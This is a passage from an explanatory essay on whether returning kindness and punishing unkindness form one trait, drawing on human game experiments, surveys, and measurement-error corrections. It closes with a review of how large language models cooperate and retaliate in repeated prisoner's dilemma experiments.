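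The separate component for inequality aversion is stronger evidence against a shared preference for fairness. If a dislike of inequality led people both to share and to punish, measures of that dislike should correlate with measures of sharing and punishing. Chapman and colleagues note that standard theories predict a link between inequality aversion and the generosity measures, but their data don't show one.

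*Econographics* still doesn't directly test the two kinds of reciprocity, because it measured third-party punishment rather than retaliation. Altruism and reciprocity also fall in the same component, so people who scored high for reciprocity may simply have been generous to everyone.

### Free riders who punish

In many public goods games with punishment, most of the punishers are also contributors. This is consistent with the one-trait argument, but it has other possible explanations. Someone who contributes a lot will see more people giving less than she does, so she has more reason to be angry. She may also have contributed only because she was afraid of being punished. Someone who contributes little may expect little from the others.

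Weber, Weisel and Gächter avoided some of these problems by measuring people's willingness to cooperate before the punishment game. Students at the University of Nottingham filled in contribution schedules and, without learning the results, joined new groups of four for a single public goods game. In the first study, of 184 students, only some groups could punish. Players in those groups saw what each member had contributed and could then assign each of them up to five points. Each point cost the punisher one token and took two from the player being punished.

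About half the students were conditional cooperators and about a quarter were free riders. The researchers left out the rest. Without punishment, conditional cooperators contributed 7.4 tokens on average and free riders 1.9. With punishment, free riders contributed almost as much as conditional cooperators.

The second study, with 272 students, tested whether the two types punished for different reasons. After everyone had contributed, a random draw determined whether each token spent on punishment would remove three tokens or one. When it removes only one, inequality aversion gives no reason to punish. The table covers players who met someone who had contributed less than they had. The counts in brackets are derived from the percentages and test results that Weber, Weisel and Gächter report.

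| Tokens removed per token spent | Conditional cooperators who punished | Free riders who punished | Average spent, conditional cooperators / free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (first study) | 44% (17 of 39) | 57% (4 of 7) | 1.14 / 1.38 |
| Three (second study) | 60% (37 of 62) | 71% (12 of 17) | 1.19 / 1.19 |
| One (second study) | 29% (16 of 56) | 39% (9 of 23) | 0.56 / 0.68 |

Free riders were slightly more likely to punish than conditional cooperators in every condition, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Both types still punished, though less, when doing so couldn't narrow the gap in earnings. They also reported similar levels of anger at people who had given less than they had. Weber, Weisel and Gächter suggest that people who are happy to exploit others may still hate being exploited.

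These results contradict models that use a single weight for both kinds of reciprocity. In such models, someone with a weight of zero might contribute out of fear of punishment, but would not pay to punish others in a game played once. The evidence is weaker than the sample sizes suggest, though, because only 47 free riders met someone who had given less. When the three comparisons are combined, free riders were about 11 percentage points more likely to punish than conditional cooperators, with a margin of error of about 16 points. The data therefore rule out conditional cooperators being much more likely to punish, as the one-trait argument predicts, but not their being slightly more likely.

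One result suggests that the two types punish for different reasons. When the other group members contributed more, conditional cooperators became more likely to punish a low contributor, while free riders became less likely to. Weber, Weisel and Gächter suggest that conditional cooperators take high contributions as evidence of a norm and punish to enforce it. If so, similar rates of punishment may reflect different mixtures of retaliation and norm enforcement.

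*Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans* (Burton-Chellew and Guerin, 2021) separated cooperation from fear of punishment by protecting some players from being punished. The plan submitted for ethical approval (Burton, 2019, *Ethics Submission*) explains the reasoning. Around 80 per cent of players in Fehr and Gächter's original experiment punished at some point, but all of them could also be punished, so nobody could tell whether the punishers would have contributed without that threat.

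In the new experiment, one member of each group of four could punish the others but could not be punished. The other three could punish one another, so they had reason to keep contributing. Players changed groups after each of five rounds and never met the same person twice. If people who punish also return cooperation, the immune players should have kept contributing, because the rest of their group was cooperating.

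In an experiment with 420 participants, players who were immune to punishment learned on average to stop contributing, but they often continued to punish. Burton-Chellew and Guerin call this hypocritical and conclude that cooperation and punishment don't form one altruistic trait.

The experiment is strong evidence against treating punishment as a kind of altruism, but weaker evidence about negative reciprocity. Once an immune player contributes nothing, nobody in the group can contribute less than he does, and members who contribute something are treating him well. If he punishes them, he isn't responding to unkindness. He may be spiteful, or he may want others to follow a rule that he ignores himself.

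### A larger study that finds some overlap

Albrecht and colleagues reached a different conclusion after studying 628 participants in Bonn. They write that cooperation and punishment go together for most people, with many exceptions. Like Weber, Weisel and Gächter, they first sorted people into types by their contribution schedules, but they measured punishment differently.

After contributing to a new public goods game, each participant saw 11 sets of contributions by the other three members, one real and ten invented, without knowing which was real. They could assign up to 10 points to each member in each set, but only their answers to the real set counted. Albrecht and colleagues used each person's 30 decisions on the invented sets to estimate how much more that person punished for each token a member failed to contribute.

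Participants were classed as pro-social punishers if the punishment they assigned clearly increased as contributions fell, and as non-punishers if they never assigned a point. Only 2.6 per cent were antisocial punishers, and another 10 per cent fitted no category. The table combines these types with the cooperation types.

| | Pro-social punishers | Non-punishers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators (382) | 210 (55%) | 133 (35%) | 39 (10%) |
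| Free riders (130) | 41 (32%) | 73 (56%) | 16 (12%) |

The people who fit the one-trait argument are the 210 conditional cooperators who punish and the 73 free riders who don't. They make up 55 per cent of the 512 people in the table but 45 per cent of the whole sample, so "most" is accurate only for the people in the table.

Some of this agreement would arise by chance, because conditional cooperators and punishers are both common. Excluding the "other" column, 283 of 457 people, or 62 per cent, fit the argument. About 52 per cent would fit it if cooperation and punishment were unrelated. The correlation between the two classifications is about 0.22, which is clearly above zero but low enough that many people could be like Ana and Ben. Raihani and Bshary list this study among the evidence against a close link.

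Among the conditional cooperators who punished, Albrecht and colleagues found little relationship between how strongly a person responded to others' contributions and how strongly she punished. The correlation between the slope of her contribution schedule and the slope of her punishment was 0.09, which was not statistically significant. The two tendencies were also associated with different personal characteristics. Women were much more likely than men to be conditional cooperators. People who said they would confront acquaintances for breaking social rules, such as the rule against driving drunk, were more likely to punish, and people who described themselves as reserved were more likely never to punish.

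The difference from Weber, Weisel and Gächter's result is too large to be due to chance. Free riders were 23 percentage points less likely than conditional cooperators to punish in Bonn and about 11 points more likely in Nottingham. The results may differ mainly because the two studies counted different people.

Suppose Ben contributes nothing in the punishment game. Nobody can give less than he does, so he has no reason to feel exploited. Albrecht and colleagues found that 270 of their 296 pro-social punishers punished members who gave less than they themselves did, and punished them more heavily the less they gave. If Ben follows this pattern, he never punishes, and the Bonn study classifies him as a non-punisher. The Nottingham comparison leaves him out because it covers only people who met someone who had given less than they had.

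This could explain the entire gap between free riders and conditional cooperators in Bonn. Suppose that free riders who contribute nothing never punish, and that the other free riders punish at the same rate as conditional cooperators, 55 per cent. If 43 per cent of free riders contributed nothing, the overall rate for free riders would be the observed 32 per cent. That share is plausible, because 59 and 41 per cent of free riders in the two Nottingham studies gave no more than 2 tokens when players could punish. To test the explanation, researchers would have to compare free riders and conditional cooperators in Bonn who contributed the same amount.

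The Nottingham design leaves out free riders who gave nothing, so it concentrates on those who took the threat of punishment seriously. If people who would punish are quicker to expect punishment from others, the remaining free riders may be unusually vengeful. The Nottingham design may therefore make the link look weaker than it is, while the Bonn design probably makes it look stronger.

The studies also measured punishment differently. Players in Nottingham reacted to contributions that they knew were real, while players in Bonn responded to a long series of mostly invented cases. If free riders punish mainly in anger, the Bonn method could reduce their punishment more than it reduces conditional cooperators' punishment. Albrecht and colleagues found that people punished no differently in the real case, but this doesn't rule that out, because the players didn't know which case was real.

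Bruhin and colleagues' estimates also suggest a partial overlap. Their strong altruists responded to both kindness and unkindness, but their moderate altruists responded only to unkindness.

### Whether strong reciprocity needs the link

If strong reciprocity is only a thesis about how groups keep cooperation going, it can be true even if the people who return kindness are not the same people who punish. Cooperation then needs enough people who punish, and a free rider loses the same amount whoever punishes him.

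In the Bonn data, two average pro-social punishers would be enough to make free riding unprofitable. For each token a member failed to contribute, the average pro-social punisher assigned about 0.14 more points, each of which removed three tokens. One punisher would therefore take away about 0.42 tokens per token withheld, less than the 0.6 tokens the member saves by withholding it. Two would take away about 0.84. This calculation does not depend on whether the punishers return favours.

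Albrecht and colleagues then tested this with actual groups. After classifying everyone, they randomly assigned 452 of the participants to 113 groups of four, which played the public goods game with punishment for ten rounds. In the last five rounds, groups with three or four pro-social punishers contributed an average of 17.2 tokens per person, compared with 14.9 in groups with three or four conditional cooperators. Both types helped raise contributions, but after accounting for how many of each a group contained, the number of members who were both made no detectable difference.

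The other 176 participants played in groups that changed every round. In these groups, the number of punishers clearly mattered, while the number of conditional cooperators had no significant effect of its own. Having more people who were both may have helped, but with only 22 sets of players the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

Strong reciprocity depends more heavily on the link when it is used to explain how cooperation evolved. Burton-Chellew and Guerin write that evolutionary models often need helping and punishing to form a single trait, so that the people who help also punish those who don't. They add that such a trait may be unstable. Someone who helps but leaves the punishing to others gets the same benefits from the group's cooperation while giving up less, so people like Ana should gradually replace people who do both.

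Other models do not require the two tendencies to be linked. Weber, Weisel and Gächter cite work in which punishment sustains cooperation even though nobody cooperates conditionally. They also cite an argument that each tendency could have evolved separately because it makes a person's commitments believable. People hesitate to cheat someone who is known to retaliate and are readier to trust someone who is known to return favours, and neither effect depends on the person having both tendencies.

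## Surveys, personality measures and measurement error

In the games, the correlation between returning kindness and punishing was between zero and about 0.2. Small samples and noisy scores can both hide a real link, so a result near zero may mean that the traits are separate or only that the study could not have detected a link. Surveys reach far more people than games, but they record what people say about themselves rather than how they act.

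### What 86 people can show

Egloff, Richter and Schmukle (2013), in *Need for conclusive evidence that positive and negative reciprocity are unrelated*, responded to Yamagishi and colleagues' finding that people who reject unfair offers are no more likely to return trust. They objected that the study had too little statistical power (the chance of detecting a real link). A study of 86 people would detect a true correlation of 0.20 only 46 per cent of the time, and one of 0.10 only 15 per cent.

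These chances are low because correlations in small samples vary a lot by luck. With 86 people, the observed correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.20, slightly more than half of studies this size will fall below that threshold and report no link. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 190 people, or about 780 if the true correlation were 0.10.

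A sample of 86 would still detect a correlation of 0.40 about 97 per cent of the time, so finding no significant correlation is good evidence that the scores in these games don't correlate that strongly. But the scores are only rough measures of the traits. Egloff and colleagues also objected that the game measures were unreliable, which would make even a strong link between the traits look weak.

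### Asking 18,646 Germans

Egloff and colleagues then looked for the link in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large annual survey of the same households. Respondents rate how well six statements describe them, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (perfectly). The wording and the 2010 average ratings shown here come from the panel's documentation.

| Scale | Statement, in short | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
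| Positive | I am prepared to return a favour | 6.42 |
| Positive | I make a special effort for people who were kind to me before | 5.88 |
| Positive | I will bear personal costs to help someone who helped me | 5.22 |
| Negative | I will avenge a serious wrong as soon as I can, at any cost | 3.18 |
| Negative | If someone puts me in a difficult position, I will do the same to them | 2.83 |
| Negative | If someone offends me, I will offend them back | 3.12 |

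Among 18,646 adults, the correlation between the positive and negative reciprocity scales was 0.002, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.012 to 0.016. Suppose half of these people count as positively reciprocal and half as negatively reciprocal, and that a person can be both. At a correlation of 0.002, 50.1 per cent of those who return favours would also retaliate, compared with 49.9 per cent of those who don't. Even at the top of the interval, the figures would be 50.8 and 49.2 per cent.

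The statements fit the definitions of the two traits only loosely. Only two explicitly mention a cost, and none covers how the respondent treats people who have done nothing to them, so someone who makes a special effort for everybody can truthfully give the second statement a 7.

The panel's statements come from the Personal Norm of Reciprocity questionnaire, which Marco Perugini and colleagues published in 2003. The original has 27 statements, nine each on positive reciprocity, negative reciprocity and belief in reciprocity. The panel's researchers kept the three that best represented each group. In a trial in 2004, the statements about belief did not form a group of their own, so the researchers left them out of the main survey. Choosing statements this way may make the two traits look more separate than they are, because a statement that reflects both is less likely to be among the best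 examples of either.

The longer scales are more consistent. *A New Measure of Interpersonal Exploitativeness* reports reliabilities of 0.86 for the positive scale and 0.90 for the negative one, compared with 0.61 and 0.82 for the panel's short versions in 2010. But longer scales don't necessarily fit the definition better. For example, one positive statement in the questionnaire is about being happy to help someone who asks politely for information, which involves no earlier favour and hardly any sacrifice.

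### How noise shrinks a correlation

Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that reflects real differences between people. The rest is noise, such as careless answers or a passing mood. Noise in one score usually has nothing to do with noise in the other, so it pulls their correlation towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If researchers know both reliabilities, they can correct for it:

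true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

If both reliabilities are 0.5, for example, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3.

Correcting the German panel's correlation of 0.002 for measurement error means dividing it by the square root of 0.61 × 0.82, or about 0.71, which barely changes it. Egloff and colleagues give a corrected interval of −0.018 to 0.023. The two reliabilities, 0.61 and 0.82, are values of Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to the statements on a scale agree with one another. Alpha can fail to reflect changes from one month to the next, because people give all the answers in one sitting.

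A stricter test of reliability is to have the same people rate the statements again, as 158 respondents did in 2005 after 30 to 49 days. According to the panel's documentation, their two scores correlated at 0.42 on the positive scale and 0.64 on the negative one. The positive scale may be less reliable partly because so many people choose ratings near the top, which leaves few differences between people to measure. With these lower reliabilities, the corrected interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.03, so random measurement error can't be hiding even a modest link between the scales.

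Opposing influences can hide one, however. Suppose that answers depend on a person's reciprocity, R, and on her general kindness, K:

Positive score = R + K

Negative score = R − K

Reciprocity raises both scores, while kindness raises the positive reciprocity score and lowers the negative one. If reciprocity and kindness vary equally and independently, the two scores have zero correlation even though reciprocity contributes to both. Wanting to look good could have the same effect as kindness, since most people admire gratitude more than revenge. A habit of agreeing with every statement would push the correlation up. These influences would have to balance almost perfectly to produce a correlation of 0.002, so separate traits are the simpler explanation. To test this, a survey could also ask how respondents treat strangers and subtract the effect of kindness from both scores.

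### How much noise the games could be hiding

Correcting for noise makes a much bigger difference to the one notable correlation between the two kinds of decision in Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand's data, the 0.15 between returning trust and second-party punishment. Their participants played each game only once, so the reliabilities have to come from elsewhere. Using the average correlations within each kind of decision, 0.41 for cooperation and 0.23 for punishment, as rough reliabilities gives

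0.15 / √(0.41 × 0.23) = 0.15 / 0.31 ≈ 0.49

A correlation of 0.49 would be substantial. If half of all people returned trust and half punished, about 75 per cent of those who returned trust would also punish, compared with about 25 per cent of those who didn't.

This figure is almost certainly too high, because the 0.15 is the largest of twelve correlations between a cooperation decision and a punishment decision. Even if all twelve true correlations were zero, the largest in a sample of 576 would average around 0.07. Dividing by 0.31 also widens the margin of error from 0.08 to about 0.27.

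The reliabilities are doubtful too. Two different cooperation games may correlate at only 0.41 because they measure partly different things, not because each is noisy. If returning trust had a reliability of 0.7 and punishment one of 0.6, the corrected correlation would be 0.23. If only what the games have in common counts as a trait, 0.41 and 0.23 are the right reliabilities, but then the correlation to correct is the average across all twelve pairs, which is close to zero and stays there after correction. The estimate of 0.49 combines the correlation from the most favourable single pair with reliabilities for whole families of games.

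If the same people played the trust game and a punishment game twice, some weeks apart, the correlation between first and second scores in each game would give that game's reliability and show whether the behaviour lasts.

Researchers who subtract a baseline, as a proper measure of reciprocity requires, need repeated measurements even more. A difference between two scores contains the noise of both, while much of what the scores have in common cancels out. When both scores have the same spread and the same reliability,

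reliability of the difference = (reliability − correlation between the scores) / (1 − correlation between the scores)

Suppose giving after a favour and giving in the baseline each have a reliability of 0.7 and correlate at 0.5. The difference between them then has a reliability of (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. Subtracting the baseline makes the score a more accurate measure of reciprocity on average, but a noisier measure of each person's reciprocity.

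More choices per person reduce the noise. In *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013) had 148 people each make 15 decisions about dividing money with someone they knew nothing about. Each person's choices gave an angle, which is 0° for someone who cares only about their own money, positive for someone who also cares about the other person's payoff and negative for someone who wants to reduce it. The participants then made choices about people whose earlier decisions they could see, which gave a second angle. Ackermann and colleagues define reciprocity as the change from the first angle to the second.

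The earlier decisions came from another 148 people, who each chose one of four ways to divide money with someone else. Almost three-quarters chose 85 each, while 4 per cent chose 85 for themselves and 15 for the other person. These 148 people didn't know that anyone would later see their choices, so the participants who responded had no reason to dismiss a generous choice as an attempt to earn a reward.

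A design like this can create a false link between the traits if researchers use the same baseline measurement for both. Suppose Gita's true angle is 20° towards a stranger, 30° towards someone kind and 10° towards someone unkind, so she moves by 10° in each direction. If a careless answer puts her baseline at 24°, she appears to move by only 6° after kindness and by 14° after unkindness. A baseline of 16° would reverse the two figures. Across many people, such errors make it look as if people who reward more tend to retaliate less. Measuring the baseline twice and using one measurement for each trait avoids the problem. Gita's angle stays above zero, so she may be giving less to an unkind person rather than paying to harm him.

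### Whether survey answers match behaviour

The German result measures very precisely what people say, but it applies to how they reward and punish only if their answers match their behaviour. Armin Falk and colleagues developed the Preference Survey Module to find questions whose answers predict behaviour. About 400 students in Bonn answered survey questions and played games for money in two sessions a week apart, with the questions and games for each preference in different sessions. The researchers kept the questions that best predicted choices in the games. The module became the basis of the Global Preference Survey, which covers more than 70 countries.

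In *The Preference Survey Module*, Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) repeated the comparison with 102 students in Tehran. The table shows how strongly answers to three questions about positive reciprocity correlated with the amount people returned in a trust game. An asterisk marks correlations that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Survey question | Bonn | Tehran |
|---|---|---|
| How much would you return in an imaginary trust game? | 0.56 | 0.26 |
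| How large a gift would you give a stranger who helped you when you were lost? | 0.35 | 0.14* |
| How willing are you to return a favour? | 0.30 | 0.01* |

The small sample doesn't easily explain why the last question failed. If the true correlation in Tehran had been 0.30, as in Bonn, a study of 102 people would have had about an 86 per cent chance of detecting it. The games for negative reciprocity were the ultimatum game and one in which people could pay to punish a partner who had defected. Answers about imaginary games again predicted behaviour, but self-descriptions did not. Kosfeld and Sharafi report the same contrast in an earlier study of about 100 people from low-income households in Kenya.

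The gift question may have failed in Tehran because of the favour it describes, in which a stranger drives the respondent to her destination. Kosfeld and Sharafi suggest that this is unusually kind in Germany but almost expected in Iran. They also asked about a stranger who pays for urgent medical treatment abroad, which would be surprising in either country. The students in Tehran offered larger gifts for the medical help, and their answers to that question predicted their choices in the trust game better than their answers about the ride did. Someone can therefore score low because she doesn't see the act as especially kind, even if she readily repays favours she does consider kind.

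The German panel relies on self-descriptions, the kind of question that did worst in Tehran. Suppose that its positive scale correlates with returning trust at 0.3, as the favour question did in Bonn, and that its negative scale correlates equally well with punishing. If the scales are connected only through this behaviour, the correlation between them will be

0.3 × (correlation between returning trust and punishing) × 0.3

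A correlation of 0.18 between the two behaviours would produce a correlation of only 0.016 between the scales, the upper limit of Egloff and colleagues' original interval. The panel's near-zero result and the 0.15 from the games can therefore both be correct. If self-descriptions predict behaviour as poorly as they did in Tehran, the panel provides almost no evidence about a link between returning trust and punishing in these games.

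Scores on the scales correlate with other things that people report about their lives. *Homo Reciprocans* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2006) found in the German data that positively reciprocal people were more likely to have a job, had more close friends and were more satisfied with life. These correlations don't show what causes what. For example, people with many good friends receive more favours, and may describe themselves as grateful for that reason.

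Zheng (2017), in *Homo Reciprocans Revisited*, used German survey data to test whether workers who earn more than similar workers repay their employers with extra effort, as they should if they regard good pay as kind treatment. Among these better-paid workers, unpaid overtime rose with relative pay, and it rose more steeply for those who scored higher on positive reciprocity. Negative reciprocity made no such difference. This pattern fits two separate traits, but it doesn't test costly retaliation, because a resentful worker loses nothing by stopping unpaid overtime.

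### When players gain experience

Surveys and games may match poorly because the games measure something too narrow to matter elsewhere, rather than because the surveys are flawed. In *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) asked whether choices in games reflect how cooperative people are in the rest of their lives. Their 276 participants in Miami played six rounds each as dictator, as first mover in the trust game and as second mover. Participants also rated their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness, and gave the researchers the addresses of five people who knew them well enough to rate them too.

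McAuliffe and colleagues had people play each game several times, so they could separate a general tendency to cooperate from habits specific to one game. They point out that Peysakhovich's single round of each game doesn't allow this. The general tendency correlated moderately with people's ratings of themselves and with their acquaintances' ratings of them. The acquaintances' ratings are stronger evidence, because someone who wants to look good may both share money in the laboratory and describe herself as generous.

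At least a week later, 200 of the participants played the games again. This time the general tendency did not significantly predict either kind of rating. Random noise within the session probably does not explain this, because reliability across the six rounds was at least 0.94 in every game, slightly higher than in the first session. Average giving in the dictator game fell from 36 per cent in the first session to 29 per cent in the second, and the average share returned in the trust game fell from 42 to 36 per cent. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that experience with the games changes what the games measure. Players may begin with habits from daily life and then learn to treat the games as a special situation.

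Because the second sample was smaller, the correlation could have lost statistical significance without shrinking much. If the explanation is right, though, it complicates the advice to measure everyone twice, because a low correlation between sessions could mean either that the game is noisy or that players have changed how they approach it. To tell which, researchers would need a comparison group who play for the first time at the later date. They would also need punishment games to test whether experience changes negative reciprocity, since this study included none.

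### What personality traits add

Personality questionnaires also separate treating people well from tolerating bad treatment. Two of the six broad traits in the HEXACO model of personality concern cooperation. People high in honesty-humility don't exploit others even when they could get away with it. People high in agreeableness, as this model defines it, are patient and forgiving, and keep cooperating with someone who has wronged them.

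Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017), in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, cite earlier work that links honesty-humility to larger repayments in the trust game and agreeableness to less second-party retaliation. The two traits correlated at only 0.27 among their own 340 participants. Someone who repays trust may therefore also be quick to retaliate, although people who avoid exploiting others are somewhat more likely to be forgiving. This overlap is an example of general kindness raising repayment and reducing retaliation, which could hide a shared tendency to reciprocate in the German survey.

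Neither questionnaire trait is the same as reciprocity, since people high in honesty-humility also tend to be generous to those who have done nothing for them.

The better-known Big Five model puts most kindly traits under a broader version of agreeableness, which psychologists can divide into politeness and compassion. Polite people restrain aggressive or exploitative impulses, and compassionate people feel concern for others. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, participants watched a dictator divide money with a recipient. Half could then pay to punish the dictator, and the other half could pay to compensate the recipient. The table shows how each trait correlated with the amounts people gave or spent.

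| Trait | Giving as dictator | Punishing the dictator | Compensating the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Politeness | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Compassion | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

Compassion clearly predicted compensation but predicted punishment at most weakly. Its link with giving disappeared once the researchers controlled for politeness. Sharing fairly and helping a victim therefore seem to reflect different kinds of kindness, and none of the four traits predicts well who will punish on a stranger's behalf.

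People's own giving was a better predictor of third-party punishment. Those who gave more as dictators also spent more on punishing, with a correlation of 0.32. This agrees with earlier evidence that people who both reject unfair offers and punish on behalf of others are unusually generous, although third-party punishment is not revenge.

In *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity*, Schug, Takagishi and colleagues (2016) examined whether the two traits depend on different abilities in young children. They tested whether 104 Japanese preschoolers understood that another person can believe something false. The children then played an ultimatum game in pairs with two fruit-scented erasers, after which the responder divided two more erasers as dictator. Children who passed the false-belief test were more likely to be generous after a fair offer, but passing had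 no detectable link with rejecting unfair offers.

Schug and colleagues expected this difference, and it would be consistent with two separate traits. But at most 52 children were responders, and a sample of that size would detect a correlation of 0.20 only about 29 per cent of the time. Children also gave up nothing by rejecting an unfair offer, because the proposer had kept both erasers, so these rejections don't meet the definition of negative reciprocity.

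## What language models do in games of reward and punishment

Most of the evidence on language models comes from repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which show whether a model answers cooperation with cooperation. These games can't measure negative reciprocity because the model has no way to give up some of its own payoff to hurt its partner. They can show positive reciprocity only when the model has nothing to gain from its partner's future goodwill, and few of the experiments isolate that situation.

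### One index for two responses

The broadest of these studies comes from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, who ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. Ten of the games concern cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. They usually lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds and listed everything that had happened so far. For each model, Affonso calculated how often it cooperated just after its partner had cooperated and how often it did so just after its partner had defected. The difference is the reciprocity index:

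index = cooperation after cooperation − cooperation after defection

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 88.3 percentage points (92.8 − 4.5), Gemini 3 Flash 83.3 (83.6 − 0.3), and GPT-4o Mini 48.9 (67.2 − 18.3). GPT-5 Nano scores only 1.1 (2.1 − 1.0) because it hardly ever cooperates.

The index adds two responses without showing how much each contributes. Suppose Ana and Ben both cooperate half the time with partners they know nothing about. Ana always cooperates with someone who has just cooperated, and treats defectors like strangers. Ben treats cooperators like strangers and never cooperates with someone who has just defected.

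| | No history | After cooperation | After defection | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50 |

Ana's index comes entirely from giving more to cooperators, and Ben's from giving less to defectors. Measuring each response separately requires the first column, which the index leaves out. Even with that column, Ben's response would not count as negative reciprocity, because he earns points by defecting against a defector.

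The same problem affects another of Affonso's measures, the "retaliation rate", which is how often a model defects after its partner has defected. GPT-5 Nano has a higher retaliation rate (99.0 per cent) than Claude Opus 4.6 (95.5 per cent), but it barely responds to what its partner does, since it also defects 97.9 per cent of the time after its partner has cooperated.

Models with similar index scores can also behave differently. DeepSeek R1 scores 27.9 and GPT-4.1 Nano 29.1, yet DeepSeek R1 cooperates about 16 percentage points more often after cooperation and 17 points more often after defection. Few models cooperate much after a defection, so the index ranks the 25 models almost exactly as their rate of cooperation after cooperation would, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two.

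The two rates have a correlation of about −0.18 across 25 models, too small a sample to distinguish that from zero. This resembles the near-zero correlations in human studies, but it doesn't show that the two traits are separate in models, because neither rate is adjusted for a baseline, neither involves giving up some of one's own payoff to punish, and models from the same developer tend to behave alike.

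### Splitting the index with the first round

A model's first move can serve as a rough baseline because its partner hasn't acted yet. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of games in which each one cooperated at different points.

| Model | Round 1 | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
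| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the part of the index that could reflect positive reciprocity is 92.8 − 100 = −7.2, and the part that reflects withdrawal is 100 − 4.5 = 95.5. None of the nine models for which Affonso gives first-round rates cooperates noticeably more after its partner has cooperated than it did in the first round. On this reading, their scores come almost entirely from withdrawing cooperation from defectors.

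The first round is a flawed baseline, though. A selfish player has good reason to cooperate when nine more rounds will follow, so the first-round cooperation rate may overstate how generous a model is to strangers. A model that always cooperates in the first round also can't cooperate more when its partner is kind. The same problem arose with Farid in the public goods game, where he already gave everything to people who had made no choice.

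The last round also lowers the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro cooperates after its partner has cooperated, because the model never cooperates in round 10, whatever its partner has done. Its partners had cooperated in about two-thirds of all the previous rounds that Affonso counted. If that share also held for round 9, leaving out the last round would raise the rate from 77.5 to about 87 per cent, the same as the model's opening rate.

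Affonso also sorts the models into types, but some of the differences between types are very small. Claude Opus 4.6, a "strict reciprocator", cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections. Gemini 3 Pro, a "grudge-holder", cooperated after about 5 of 181, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 cooperated after about 3 of 195. That rate is low enough for a grudge-holder by Affonso's definition, but he lists the model as a strict reciprocator.

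### Cooperation with nothing left to gain

In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's score and can't earn anything later. Affonso notes that people typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time then. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro stop cooperating altogether, as a selfish player would, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperates in more than half of its games.

Most of that cooperation goes to partners who have just cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 41 of its 72 games. Since it cooperated only about 8 times after a defection across all rounds, at least 33 of those 41 moves must have followed cooperation. This is the best evidence for positive reciprocity in the study, because the model gives up points for a partner who has cooperated and has no later round in which to repay it.

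The model may instead be generous to everyone except defectors, in which case it would have cooperated just as often with a partner who had made no choice. Or it may copy its partner's last move regardless of how many rounds are left. Affonso interprets the behaviour as cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that these models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. The sample is also small, since the frontier models played each combination of game and opponent only once.

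### Asking for a response to every outcome

Researchers learn little about how a model responds to defection if its partners rarely defect. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this problem with something close to the strategy method. They described the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma to each model and asked for its next move, repeating the question 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes. They also asked 50 times for an opening move. The table shows how many of the 50 moves in each case were cooperative, for four of the models.

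| Previous round | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (opening move) | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 |
| Both cooperated | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the partner defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Only the model defected | 50 | 1 | 0 | 49 |
| Both defected | 50 | 21 | 0 | 28 |

The fifth model, GPT-5, cooperated 27 times out of 50 after it alone had defected. Pal and colleagues place its strategy between those of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

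These answers give a real example of the flaw in the reciprocity index. If all four outcomes are equally common, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperates 100 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and 50 per cent after its partner defects. GPT-4o's figures are 50 and 0 per cent. Both models score 50, as Ana and Ben do, but Claude Sonnet 4 always returns cooperation and goes back to cooperating after mutual defection, while GPT-4o never cooperates again once either player has defected.

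On the same assumption, Llama 3.3 70B would score 58 in Pal and colleagues' data, because it cooperates 99 per cent of the time after cooperation and 41 per cent after defection. In Affonso's data the same model scores −7.9, because it cooperates more often after defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent). Affonso pooled ten different games, showed the model the whole history and used a setting that makes answers more random. Pal and colleagues used one game, described one earlier round and chose settings that make answers nearly deterministic. Any of these differences could have affected the score. A trait should persist across situations, but Llama's score changes sign between the two studies.

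Pal and colleagues also varied the chance that the game would end after each round, from 1 to 50 per cent. A model that cooperates for future gain should cooperate less when the game is likely to end sooner. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama didn't change at all.

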